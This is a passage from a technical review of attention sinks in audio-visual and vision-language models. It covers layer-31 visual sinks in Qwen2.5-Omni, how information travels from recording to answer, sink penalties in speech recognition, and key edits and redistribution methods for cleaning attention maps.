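### A sudden rise in attention at layer 31

In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) studied the same model on multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter. They measured attention from the last token, which predicts that letter. The token's attention to sound and video faded through most of the model, but its attention to video rose sharply at layer 31 and stayed high through the last layer.

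The attention maps show that the increase comes from a small number of video tokens, usually the first token of a frame. These tokens receive concentrated attention at layer 31 but do not stand out at layer 30. Their hidden states have much larger norms than those of other tokens, with massive activations in dimensions 318, 1819 and 1874. The text sink in the system prompt has massive activations in the same three dimensions.

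The text sink appears much earlier than the visual sinks. In the four layers that Suharitdamrong and colleagues plotted, the text sink is absent at layer 0 and present at layer 15, while the visual sinks are absent at layer 30 and present at layer 31. A plot of attention by type of input would show attention returning to the video late, which a reader could easily mistake for a final check of the video before the model answers.

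Suharitdamrong and colleagues tested that interpretation by blocking attention in layer 31 and every later layer. They used AV-SpeakerBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about who says what in a video.

| Attention blocked in layers 31 to 35 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 42.24% |
| From the last token to video | 42.24% |
| From all text tokens to video | 42.31% |
| From all text tokens to video and audio | 42.52% |

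Guessing would give 25%, so accuracy could have fallen by about 17 points, but it didn't fall at all. This is strong evidence that these questions don't require any direct attention to sound or video in the last five layers. The result covers all the video tokens, so the ordinary ones are as dispensable in those layers as the sinks. The experiment counts only correct answers, so it could have missed small changes in the probability of the right letter.

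Suharitdamrong and colleagues call the attention to the sinks a mechanical artefact of the sink tokens' massive activations. The experiment supports the practical part of this claim, that the spike in attention carries nothing needed for the answer. It doesn't show that the activations cause the attention. Showing that would require changing the tokens' hidden states or keys, as Zhang and colleagues did with the keys in other models.

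### From the recording to the question to the answer

If the answer doesn't depend on sound or video in the last layers, the information must reach the text in earlier layers. Suharitdamrong and colleagues traced it with knockouts in windows of seven layers, on questions the model answered correctly. One of the benchmark's questions asks who speaks right before a notebook is opened, so the model has to find a moment in the video and match it to a voice.

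In the early and middle layers, video tokens exchange information across frames, and blocking this exchange lowered the probability of the right answer on almost every kind of question. Blocking exchange between parts of the audio had little effect, probably because the audio encoder had already combined them. Exchange between sound and picture mattered mainly when a question required matching the two closely. Most of this exchange ran from video to audio. Each frame's tokens come before its sound in the sequence, so the audio can attend to the matching frame, but the frame can attend only to earlier sound.

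The question tokens then collect information from sound and video in the middle layers, and in later layers this information passes from the question to the last token. Blocking the last token's direct attention to sound and video had almost no effect at any depth, while blocking the question's attention to them substantially lowered the probability of the right answer. Within the question, most of the information ends up at the letter of the correct option, some of it directly and some through the other words of the question.

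Earlier studies found the same route in models that take images or silent video. In 2025, Kim, Kim and Han also found that visual information in video models comes together at the option tokens before the answer. Audio-visual models use both sound and video to answer questions about what someone said, but rely almost entirely on video for purely visual questions.

The amount of visual input also changes the size of these effects. On questions about speech, blocking the question's attention to video lowered the probability of the right answer by about 10% when the model received two frames per second. With one frame per second, the drop was 4.2%, and the route and layers were the same.

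Attention maps are usually drawn from the last token, which is therefore a poor choice for this model on multiple-choice questions. A map from the last token to the video can't show information that travels through the question's tokens, and in layers 31 to 35 it shows mostly sinks. A map from the question's tokens in the middle layers, especially from the letter of the correct option, is closer to the step where the information moves, but it needs the same checks for sinks.

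The route changes when a prompt contains several images and recordings. In one set of tasks, the model had to match a recording to one of four images, or an image to one of four recordings. The four candidates came first, then the question, then the item to be matched. The question's tokens could not collect information about the item because they came before it, so the item's own tokens collected information from the candidates and the question. The last token attended to the item's tokens in the late layers. A second route ran from the candidates to the option letters and then to the last token. Blocking the letters of the wrong options raised the probability of the right answer, which suggests that the options compete.

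In both layouts, the information collects at tokens late in the prompt. Causal attention makes this likely because only later tokens can attend to everything the model needs to compare.

### Discarding the recording halfway through

If the question's tokens contain all the information needed for the answer by some layer, the model should not need the recording after that layer. Suharitdamrong and colleagues discarded the audio and video tokens after layer 26, and the words of the question, except the answer options, after layer 29. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last row covers 1,047 questions from a second benchmark, WorldSense.

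| Questions | Nothing discarded | Audio discarded | Video discarded | Audio, video and question text discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 50.25 | 50.25 | 50.75 | 49.75 |
| Visual recognition | 46.58 | 47.55 | 46.10 | 46.59 |
| Visual counting | 43.90 | 44.39 | 43.90 | 42.93 |
| Speech counting | 26.39 | 26.74 | 26.74 | 26.04 |
| WorldSense, all categories | 45.75 | 45.94 | 45.85 | 46.23 |

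None of the changes exceeds one point. The gain on WorldSense is five questions, so it is better read as no change. Speech counting provides little evidence because the model was close to guessing before anything was discarded.

Discarding everything reduced the time to process the prompt by only about 9%, from 2,289 to 2,089 milliseconds, because the model had already done most of its computation by layer 26. For attribution, this result is more useful than the masking experiment because it shows that the model can do without the recording in the last nine layers rather than just the last five.

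### How far the sink objection reaches

Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that the deep-layer integration reported for captioning may be attention to sinks. They add that captioning and question answering may use different routes in the late layers, and the evidence favours the second explanation.

The visual sinks they identified begin at layer 31, but the rise in attention to video during captioning covers layers 15 to 30. Their own plots show neither concentrated attention nor unusually long hidden states among the video tokens at layer 30. Sinks of this kind therefore can't explain most of the rise. (Weaker sinks could still account for some of it, and neither paper measures their share layer by layer.)

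The attention patterns also differ between the tasks before layer 31. The last token of a multiple-choice prompt gives the video less and less attention, while the words of a caption give it more. Almost every word of a caption requires new details, and a short prompt such as "describe what you see and hear" has few tokens in which to store them in advance. A multiple-choice prompt names the possible answers, so the model can compare them with the recording while it processes the question. This would explain why caption words attend to the video directly and an answer letter doesn't.

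The knockouts fit this explanation. For multiple-choice questions, blocking direct attention from the last token to the recording had almost no effect. For captions of mismatched clips, blocking direct attention from the generated words changed the scores by 40% to 50%. Misread attention weights alone can't explain those changes, because the captioning claim doesn't rest on the weights.

One example also suggests that sinks are not the explanation. Selvakumar and colleagues describe a video of a helicopter over a city with the sound of a crying baby and a child speaking. The model wrote that the helicopter could be heard and that its sound was "clear and distinct". In the middle and deeper layers, attention from this phrase fell on the helicopter. A sink would not follow the object that the phrase names, though a single example is weak evidence.

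The captioning study is less precise about the final layers, where its effects are largest. A nine-layer window centred on layer 30 covers layers 26 to 34, so a large effect there could come entirely from layers 26 to 30. Every window centred on layer 27 or later includes at least one layer where the visual sinks are active. The gradual decline that starts around layer 15 does not have this problem, because the window centred there ends at layer 19.

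Results from a different model, VideoLLaMA 2, give some further support to the view that layers before the very end are important. *Prior Dominance in Audio-Visual LLMs* tests the model on conflicting sound and picture, and reports that 21 heads involved in resolving the conflict cluster at layers 15 to 18 and that the model's output settles at about layer 25. Layer numbers don't carry over exactly from one model to another, so these results make the captioning account more plausible but don't confirm it.

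Suharitdamrong and colleagues are therefore right about the spike at layer 31, and their result is a good reason not to cite the spike as evidence that the model relies on video in late layers. Their objection doesn't overturn the finding that video influences captions in layers 15 to 30. The two papers use "deep layers" to refer to different parts of the model, and the model probably uses its layers differently for the two papers' tasks.

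### An experiment that could decide it

A direct test would have the model caption the sounds in each mismatched clip and also answer a multiple-choice question about them. Experimenters would first identify the visual sinks using other clips and different questions, to avoid choosing tokens by their effect on the result.

They would then block attention in three ranges, layers 15 to 22, 23 to 30 and 31 to 35. In each range they would block only the sinks, then all the other video tokens, and then a random set of video tokens equal in number to the sinks. They would do this once for the question's tokens and once for the generated words, because the video can reach a caption through either. They would measure the probability of the correct sound word or answer letter.

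If the captioning account is right, blocking the ordinary video tokens in layers 15 to 30 should raise the probability of the correct sound words, and blocking the sinks should do little. If the picture's apparent influence comes from sinks, blocking those few tokens should produce nearly the whole effect. If the difference comes from the tasks, the ordinary video tokens should directly affect the generated caption but not the answer letter. Blocking layers 31 to 35 alone would also show whether the captioning effects in the final windows come from the layers with visual sinks.

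### Hundreds of tokens under the name of sinks

Another study of the same family of models appears to reach the opposite conclusion about sinks. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probing Cross-modal Information Hubs in Audio-Visual LLMs* that audio-visual models store information that has crossed from one source to the other mainly in sinks.

Jung and colleagues used clips that the model could identify from the sound but not from the picture. They erased the sound, which made the model choose a wrong answer. They then restored the hidden states of selected video tokens to what they had been when the sound was present, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back:

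$$\text{IE}(S) = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{right answer}) - P_{\text{erased}}(\text{right answer}).$$

Here $S$ is the set of restored tokens. A positive effect means that these video tokens contained information from the sound. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, in percentage points of probability.

| Video tokens restored | Number of tokens | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,440 | 7.83 |
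| Tokens showing the object | 580 | 3.53 |
| Sinks | 605 | 6.99 |
| Random | 605 | 4.05 |
| Sinks attended to mostly by audio tokens | 302 | 6.57 |
| Sinks attended to mostly by video tokens | 302 | 0.89 |

The sinks recovered clearly more than the same number of random tokens. Under a stricter definition that selected 243 sinks, they still recovered more, 5.50 points against 1.87 for random tokens. Jung and colleagues found the same tendency in most of their five models, in both directions between sound and picture. They also found that the exchange peaks in the middle layers, which agrees with Suharitdamrong and colleagues.

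The disagreement about sinks comes mostly from different definitions. Jung and colleagues start from the sink-dimension value of Kang and colleagues, count how often each token passes the threshold across the layers, and keep the tokens with the highest counts, up to a fixed fraction of the sequence. In the table, 605 of 1,440 video tokens (42%) count as sinks by this method, and 17% qualify even under the stricter definition. Suharitdamrong and colleagues, by contrast, discuss a sparse set of very bright tokens that appears only at layer 31. Both papers can be right, because a broad group of tokens with raised values in certain dimensions can carry information even if the brightest few carry none.

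The broad definition is also open to an objection from Yoo and colleagues, who found that this score labels far too many tokens in Qwen2.5-Omni. A high count may mean that a token has absorbed a lot of context, whether or not it receives unusual attention. The results therefore don't show that a bright visual sink in an attention map contains audio information.

The difference between the two halves of the sinks is striking, but the explanation for it is incomplete. When audio tokens attend to a video token, they take information from it, so this attention doesn't explain how the video token acquired information about the sound. Position could account for part of the difference. The first video tokens come before any sound and can't contain information about it, so a method that placed many early tokens in one half would automatically lower that half's score.

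The video tokens also carry little information about the sound compared with the audio tokens. In the 7B version, restoring all the video tokens recovered 9.6 points of probability, while restoring the audio tokens recovered 63.7. Most of the sound information used in the answer evidently stayed in the audio tokens until it passed to the text tokens.

Jung and colleagues used their division of the sinks to reduce hallucinated objects in captions. Their method strengthens attention to sinks that the other modality attends to and weakens attention to the rest. On animal clips, the share of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's captions that contained a hallucinated object fell from 48.2% to 36.9%. A combined measure of the captions' accuracy and completeness also fell, from 55.2 to 52.4, so some of the improvement came with a loss of correct content.

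### Sinks that appear while a model learns to transcribe

In speech recognition, attention sinks can do measurable harm. Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, studied Llama-AVSR, a system that transcribes speech from sound, lip movements or both. It passes the output of pretrained audio and video encoders to a Llama language model, first averaging neighbouring vectors to shorten the sequence.

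The language model already had a text sink at the first token. During fine-tuning for transcription, more sinks appeared at tokens with little content, such as the markers that open and close the audio and video, and words in the instruction. Anand and colleagues suggest that the model uses these tokens because they appear in every training example. The new sinks have massive activations in the same dimensions as the first token, starting in the feed-forward network of layer 2. Their hidden states also point in nearly the same direction as the first token's.

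Anand and colleagues tested the direction by rotating hidden states without changing their length. Rotating a new sink towards an ordinary token removed both its massive activation and the excess attention. Rotating an ordinary token towards the first token turned it into a sink. The method resembles the key edits of Zhang and colleagues, but it changes the whole hidden state, so it can't separate the effects of the key and the value.

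The remedy is an extra penalty during fine-tuning, which discourages other tokens from pointing in the same direction as the first:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{(N-1)(L-2)}\sum_{\ell=2}^{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\cos^2\!\bigl(H_i^{\ell}, H_0^{\ell}\bigr).$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss for transcription. In the second, $H_i^\ell$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, token 0 is the first token, and $N$ and $L$ are the numbers of tokens and layers. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only during training, so it doesn't slow the finished model.

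The table compares word error rates, roughly the percentage of words the system gets wrong. The averaging factor is the number of encoder vectors combined into one token.

| Input | Averaging factor | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 2.62% | 2.61% |
| Sound | 16 | 4.83% | 3.91% |
| Sound | 32 | 12.92% | 11.50% |
| Lip movements | 1 | 25.84% | 25.63% |
| Lip movements | 5 | 45.19% | 34.08% |
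| Both | 1 for sound, 1 for video | 2.26% | 2.22% |
| Both | 4 for sound, 2 for video | 2.44% | 2.42% |
| Both | 16 for sound, 5 for video | 4.15% | 3.72% |

The penalty made almost no difference when the system kept most of its tokens, but it helped when averaging left only a few. It helped most in lip reading with an averaging factor of 5, where errors fell by a quarter. Anand and colleagues conclude that the new sinks harm the system under strong compression, when attention to a marker may take attention away from scarce information about the speech.

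The effect of the sinks may be somewhat smaller than the table suggests. Anand and colleagues tried three values of $\lambda$ and reported the best, which favours the penalty. The penalty also applies to every token, so it could help in ways unrelated to sinks. However, most ordinary tokens were already nearly perpendicular to the first token, so the penalty acts mainly on the sinks. An existing method that redistributes attention after training helped less. For sound alone with an averaging factor of 32, it reduced the error rate from 12.92% to 12.81%, while the penalty reduced it to 11.50%.

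These sinks can distort an attribution because they are the markers directly before and after the recording. They contain no sound, but if software counts everything from the opening to the closing marker as audio, it adds the attention they receive to the audio's total. The markers should count as text or have their own category.

### Models that take only sound

There is little evidence that individual audio tokens become strong sinks. In Llama-AVSR the added sinks are markers and instruction words, and the bright tokens at layer 31 of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B belong to the video. Jung and colleagues label many audio tokens as sinks, but their method always selects a fixed fraction of the sequence. The best hint that an audio token can be a sink comes from Park and colleagues, who measured the attention among audio tokens and then excluded the attention to a sink. Patterns in the remaining attention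 were just as predictable as before, so the sink could not have accounted for them.

These patterns differ from the isolated bright dots that sinks produce in images. Park and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Omni-3B different questions about the same spoken passage and, for each question, took the 25% of audio tokens that received the most attention from the end of the prompt. The overlap between these sets was 0.71, which means that about 83% of the tokens in one set were also in the other. The overlap for random sets was 0.14. These tokens would look like sinks if the test were whether they stay the same when the question changes.

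The audio tokens that receive the most attention contain useful information. Park and colleagues found that a linear formula can predict which tokens these will be from the audio encoder's output, before the language model runs. When they deleted the 10% of tokens that the formula ranked highest in Voxtral, a speech model, the word error rate rose by 53 percentage points more than when they deleted other tokens of the same loudness. Deleting the top-ranked tokens also did more harm than deleting equally loud ones in Phi-4 and, on multiple-choice questions, in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B.

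Attention may stay on the same parts of a recording when the question changes because those parts contain speech that matters for almost any question. Changing the question is therefore a weaker test for sinks here than in a photograph with several separate objects. Only an intervention can show whether the model can do without the tokens that keep receiving attention.

Total attention to a recording is not a reliable sign that the model has described it correctly. *From Attention to Semantics* (2026) examined captions by Audio Flamingo 3, a model that takes sound and text. Attention to the audio peaked in layers 15 to 22 and was about as high for sounds the model had invented as for real ones. However, attention could fall on different parts of the recording for the two kinds of sound, so its position may be informative even when its total is not.

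*Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (2026) replaces each recording with silence of the same length to isolate the effect of the sound on the model. This could also help to find audio sinks, because it removes the content of the input but keeps its length. A position that receives as much attention in silence as in speech is probably a sink, while a drop in attention suggests that the model was responding to the sound.

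## Removing sinks from a map and reading what remains

Someone who has found the visual sinks in an attention map can delete them from the map, leave out the heads that attend to them, or edit the model's keys so that the sinks stop attracting attention. The first two methods change only how the map is drawn, but editing the keys changes the model's computation, so the new map describes the original model only if the output stays almost the same.

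### Dropping tokens and rescaling

The simplest method sets the flagged tokens $S$ to zero and rescales the rest so that the shares again sum to one:

$$r'_j = \frac{r_j}{1-\sum_{s\in S} r_s} \quad\text{for } j \notin S .$$

Rescaling the map after removing sinks brightens all the remaining tokens by the same factor. Their order stays the same, so a single missed sink can be the brightest spot left. Suppose four sinks hold 66% of the attention to an image, a weaker fifth sink holds 2%, and the brightest target token holds 1.5%. If the detector finds and removes only the first four, the remaining tokens become about 2.9 times brighter, which raises the fifth sink to 5.9% and the target token to 4.4%.

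Some methods look for isolated peaks instead of using a sink detector. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, compare each patch with its eight neighbours. If its score is more than ten times the highest score among them, they replace it with the neighbours' average. This removes a lone sink, but two adjacent sinks protect each other, and an object that covers only one token may vanish. (They attribute the isolated peaks to patches that resemble the real evidence in texture or edges, so they did not design the filter for sinks.)

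*Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) smooths attention peaks while the model runs, but only in the heads whose attention to the image is most concentrated. It replaces a suspect token's score with an average over the token and its eight neighbours, then rescales. Because the average includes the token itself, it can't reduce a peak by more than a factor of nine. A sink with 900 times the uniform share would still have about 100 times that share before rescaling. A head that locates a small object precisely also has concentrated attention, so the method may blur the object too.

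### Keeping only some of the heads

Kang and colleagues choose their image-centric heads separately for each text token. They discard heads that give the image less than 20% of their attention. For the others they compute the visual non-sink ratio, the fraction of the attention to the image that goes to tokens other than sinks:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\sum_{j\in I\setminus S}\alpha_{i,j}}{\sum_{j\in I}\alpha_{i,j}} .$$

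They keep heads with a ratio of at least 0.5, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the task type. In their examples, heads with a high ratio attend to the object in the question, while heads with a low ratio have scattered attention. They use this selection to choose which heads to modify, but it can also be used to choose which heads to include in an average map.

A head that passes may still have a bright sink. In LLaVA-1.5, a head with a ratio of 0.8 could put 20% of its image attention on one sink and spread the other 80% over 575 tokens, an average of 0.14% each. The sink would be more than 140 times as bright as the average non-sink token, so sinks still need to be dropped from the map. A high ratio also doesn't mean the head focuses on anything in particular, since a head that spreads its attention evenly over the image has a high ratio too.

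The selected heads vary from word to word. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, more heads qualified at the beginning of "Subway" than at "in". Maps for two words may therefore average different heads, which makes a comparison between them harder to interpret.

### Editing the keys before the softmax

Zhang and colleagues remove visual sinks by changing the keys that attract the attention. They flag image tokens by the centred key cosine, with a threshold of 0.5 and a limit of 2% of the image tokens per layer. For each flagged token they then apply

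$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \Bigl(k_j\cdot\hat u-\operatorname{median}_{j'\in I}\,(k_{j'}\cdot\hat u)\Bigr)\,\hat u ,$$

where $\hat u$ is the direction of the text sink's key. If a sink's key has a component of 6 along that direction and the median image key has −1, the edit subtracts 7 and leaves the sink at −1. The rest of the key stays the same, as do all queries and values. The token can therefore still attract attention through its content, which a dropped token can't.

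The table shows the effect on V\*. The text sink's share is the portion of the question's attention that it receives, and the last column is the percentage of answers that stayed the same.

| Model | Largest share of image attention held by one token | Brightest token on the target | Text sink's share | Accuracy | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% → 4% | 0% → 47% | 57% → 67% | 73% → 73% | 99% |
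| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24% → 5% | 0% → 41% | 54% → 68% | 73% → 73% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% → 5% | 0% → 72% | 44% → 65% | 71% → 68% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 57% → 2% | 0% → 16% | 40% → 51% | 50% → 50% | 97% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 4% → 3% | 28% → 23% | 63% → 63% | 68% → 61% | 81% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 15% → 13% | 1% → 0% | not reported | 68% → 65% | 85% |

In the first four models, which have full attention and substantial visual sinks, removing the sinks changes the map a lot but barely changes the answers. The target receives about as much attention as before. Where it becomes the brightest spot, this is only because the brighter sinks are gone. In Pixtral-12B, another token is still brighter than the target in 84% of images.

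Accuracy in these four models changes by at most three points. Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' first-word predictions with and without the edit. The KL divergence between the two, which is zero when probability distributions are identical, was between 0.001 and 0.004 nats. They repeated the comparison for InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B over reasoning of up to 192 tokens, and the divergence stayed at a few thousandths of a nat per token. A map from the edited model therefore fairly describes the attention in the original model, apart from the sinks.

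Zhang and colleagues call visual sinks "borrowed" because the attention freed by removing them returns to the text sink. In a similar example from *VisiPruner* (2025), removing visual sinks that held 5.3% of the attention raised the text sinks' share by 5.1 percentage points. This is weaker evidence of a connection between the two kinds of sink than it seems because, as *Beyond the Sink Token* points out, editing only a sink's score preserves the attention ratios among all the other tokens. Most of the freed attention therefore goes to the text sink, which already has by far the most. If the scores of ordinary image tokens were lowered instead, such as those on a street sign, most of the attention they lost would also go to the text sink. The better evidence for a connection is that the keys of the two kinds of sink point in the same direction.

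### Does editing find more than dropping?

Zhang and colleagues compared the key edit with dropping bright tokens from the raw map. The table shows how often the brightest remaining token was on the target, averaged over the upper half of the layers for 100 V\* images.

| Model | Raw map | Tokens above 100 times the uniform share dropped | Tokens above 10 times dropped | Keys edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
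| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 17% | 10% | 39% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% | 18% | 28% | 66% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% | 9% | 3% | 14% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62% | 50% | 5% | 61% |

The high threshold leaves weaker sinks in the map, and the low one usually removes the target too. In InternVL3-8B, which has almost no visual sinks, dropping bright tokens makes a good map worse, while the key edit barely changes it.

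However, the two methods differ in how they choose sinks as well as how they remove them, because dropping picks tokens by their attention and the edit picks them by their keys. Zhang and colleagues didn't test dropping the tokens that the key cosine flags. At a single layer, both methods preserve the attention ratios among the remaining tokens, so they would probably give similar maps if they used the same list of sinks. Someone who can compute the cosine but doesn't want to modify the model could reasonably drop the flagged tokens instead.

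Cleaning is most useful when nobody knows in advance which layer gives a good raw map, or when an average includes layers with sinks.

### Choosing where to zoom in

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a cleaned map is more useful for cropping. The model reasons about a question until its next word becomes uncertain (entropy above 1 nat, after at least 32 tokens). The method then crops the most-attended window from the original photograph, inserts it into the reasoning as a second image, and lets the model continue. It edits the keys only in a separate pass that chooses the window, so the model that writes the answer is unmodified.

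The table gives results on V\*. A crop counts as a hit if it contains the centre of a target box.

| Model | Hits, raw map | Hits, cleaned map | Accuracy without a crop | Change with raw crop | Change with cleaned crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22% | 90% | 79.1% | +2.1 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 8% | 89% | 82.2% | −2.1 | +2.6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 13% | 38% | 48.7% | +4.2 | +7.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 80% | 88% | 69.1% | +7.3 | +8.9 |
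| InternVL3-8B | 91% | 91% | 70.7% | +5.8 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 82% | 76% | 70.2% | +3.1 | +1.6 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, crops from the raw map miss the target in 78% of cases, and crops from the cleaned map miss it in 10%. The crop window covers a ninth of the image, so a randomly placed window would contain a given point about 11% of the time. Crops from the raw maps of Qwen3-VL-4B and Pixtral-12B do about as well as chance.

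The gains in accuracy are much less dramatic. V\* has only 191 questions. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the cleaned map led to a better answer than the raw map on seven questions and a worse one on four, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger when all the benchmarks are taken together. In 28 comparisons between the two maps, cropping added 4.1 points on average with the cleaned map and 2.9 with the raw one. The cleaned map was significantly better in seven comparisons and significantly worse in none.

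Crops from Pixtral-12B's raw map raised accuracy by 4.2 points even though 87% of them missed the target. Some of the gain may come from adding a second image, or from the text that introduces it. A run with randomly placed crops would show how much, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one. The hit rates are therefore better evidence about the map than the accuracy is.

### Moving the sinks' attention to the image

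Kang and colleagues use sinks for a different purpose. They argue that models attend too little to images and that the attention on sinks is a surplus the model could use better. In each image-centric head they take a fraction $p$ of the attention from every sink and collect it in a budget $\Omega$:

$$\Omega = p\sum_{j\in S_{\text{all}}}\alpha_{i,j}, \qquad \alpha'_{i,j} = \alpha_{i,j} + \Omega\,\frac{\alpha_{i,j}}{\sum_{m\in I\setminus S}\alpha_{i,m}} \quad\text{for } j\in I\setminus S .$$

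Here $S_{\text{all}}$ includes the text sink as well as the visual sinks. The other image tokens share the budget in proportion to the attention they already receive. Kang and colleagues set $p$ to 0.6 and apply the method to every text token in every layer except the last.

The scores improved on every benchmark for all six models they tested. The table shows some of the results, as percentages.

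| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (questions about scenes) | 62.0 → 63.5 | 64.5 → 64.7 | 63.2 → 63.5 |
| VizWiz (questions from blind people) | 50.0 → 53.7 | 65.4 → 67.7 | 63.0 → 65.1 |
| TextVQA | 58.2 → 58.6 | 84.3 → 84.9 | 77.3 → 78.0 |
| POPE, accuracy | 84.8 → 85.9 | 87.5 → 88.2 | 87.8 → 88.6 |
| MMVP (pairs of images that CLIP confuses) | 3.3 → 9.3 | 52.1 → 55.6 | 51.3 → 56.7 |
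| CV-Bench, 2D questions | 56.8 → 57.6 | 63.5 → 63.6 | 61.8 → 62.1 |

Most of the gains are small, especially in the two newer models, but they are consistent. Kang and colleagues chose their settings on a random 10% of some benchmarks and reported results on the full benchmarks, which slightly favours the method. Qwen2-VL-7B's result on MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 grades 96 answers, looks doubtful because the score rose from 2.41 to 4.09 while the share of answers with hallucinations fell only from 44.1% to 43.5%.

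The method has to be limited to selected heads. When Kang and colleagues applied it to every head of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model could no longer produce usable answers, so its scores on POPE, MME and MM-Vet all fell to zero.

### Why redistribution helped in one study and not in the other

Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this redistribution on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. They moved attention from the flagged image tokens to the rest of the image, either in all heads or only in heads with more than half their attention on the image. Attention to the target rose by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B. Accuracy stayed flat in both models, and 3% to 11% of answers changed.

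The most important difference is probably that Kang and colleagues' method also moves attention from the text sink. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the text sink, 5% to visual sinks, 25% to other image tokens and 10% to other text, which qualifies it as image-centric at a cut-off of 0.8. Their method moves 0.6 of the 65% on sinks, or 39%, to the other image tokens, raising their share from 25% to 64%. Moving only the visual sinks' 5%, as Zhang and colleagues did, raises that share to 30% and leaves the image's total attention unchanged.

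Visual sinks can't supply much of Kang and colleagues' budget at that cut-off. They hold at most 20% of a selected head's attention to the image, so moving 60% of that share to the other image tokens could increase the attention those tokens receive by at most 15%. Any larger increase has to come from the text sink. The benchmark gains are therefore evidence that some heads benefit from attending more to the image and less to the text sink, but they provide little evidence about whether visual sinks waste attention.

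This would also explain why the models collapse when Kang and colleagues' method is applied to every head. The method takes 60% of the text sink's attention even in heads that add almost nothing because they attend to the sink, and forces those heads to pass on image information that later layers don't normally receive from them. Zhang and colleagues' version left the text sink alone, and the models kept working even when it was applied to every head. No experiment has yet tested the two sources of attention separately. That would require running Kang and colleagues' method once with only the text sink in the budget and once with only the visual sinks.

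Kang and colleagues also exclude heads dominated by visual sinks, which neither of Zhang and colleagues' variants does. These heads give the target less attention than a uniform spread would, so redistributing their attention in proportion mostly strengthens other tokens. The size of the tests matters too, because one point on V\* is about two questions. A gain of half a point, like several of those in Qwen2-VL-7B, would not be detectable there.

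A model's answers may be insensitive to changes in attention more generally. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) replaces attention scores with preset values and concludes that much of the attention in current models is redundant.

Another way to raise accuracy is to change how ordinary tokens compete with each other. *Beyond the Sink Token* presents SHRINK, which reduces the part of every key that lies along the text sink's key, in heads that give at least 20% of their attention to the image or to the question. For two tokens $i$ and $j$, the log of their attention ratio changes by

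$$\Delta\log\frac{a_j}{a_i} = -\beta\,c\,(q\cdot\hat u)\,\bigl((k_j-k_i)\cdot\hat u\bigr),$$

where $\beta$ is the fraction removed and $c$ is the usual scaling of the scores. Two tokens whose keys differ along $\hat u$ therefore change places in the ranking more easily, which can't happen when an edit affects only the sinks. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose by 5.1 points in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 2.7 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but by less than one point in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-4B. Unfinished or ambiguous answers counted as wrong, so part of the improvement may come from clearer answers. A map drawn with SHRINK switched on would describe the modified model, not the original.

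Strengthening sinks can also help. In *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes*, Xiaofeng Zhang and colleagues reduce hallucination by changing the attention heads in an early layer. They find the head with the densest visual sinks and copy its attention pattern to the layer's other heads.

### Where cleaning fails

The key edit doesn't work on Gemma 4, whose visual sinks take the place of a text sink that lies outside the sliding window. The edit reduces the strongest image token's share of the image attention by only about two percentage points. In Gemma-4-12B, it also shifts the first-word predictions by 0.53 nats, over a hundred times as much as in Qwen3-VL-8B. Zhang and colleagues instead read the raw map from two full-attention layers, and the resulting crops hit the target in 50% to 84% of cases, depending on model size.

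In small models, the edit can create sinks. At layer 2 of Qwen3-VL-2B, it flags tokens whose keys have only a small component along the text sink's direction. Moving that component to the median raises the tokens' attention to nearly 1,000 times the uniform share. Accuracy falls by 7 points on V\* and by 13 to 14 points on HR-Bench, where longer inputs lead to more flagged tokens. Leaving the first quarter of the layers unedited brings V\* accuracy back to 65%, compared with 66% for a second run of the unedited model. Anyone who edits keys should therefore compare the answers with and without the edit before reading the map.

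Wrongly flagging a token does more damage when the method drops the token than when it edits the token's key. In Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, dropping the tokens flagged by their sink-dimension value would have erased the helicopter that the question was about. In Pixtral-12B, the key edit flags extra tokens, but the cleaned map is still better than the raw one.

Removing sinks also leaves other fixed biases in the map. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) reports that attention in several models concentrates along the image border. The edge bias that Zhang and colleagues found after the key edit is strongest in Pixtral-12B, where tokens next to the end-of-row markers fall just below the threshold. At the layers they use for cropping in Qwen3-VL, the border receives no more attention than expected by chance.

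### A tidy map and a wrong answer

Liu and colleagues compared attention with the image regions that people had marked as evidence in VisualCOT, a collection of questions about images. In the deeper layers, the marked regions received more attention than the rest of the image whether or not the model answered correctly. In one example, the model attended to the right part of a picture of a Logitech product but wrongly connected the brand with a "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in text. An attention map would show that the model attended to the correct region, but it wouldn't show the likely source of the error.

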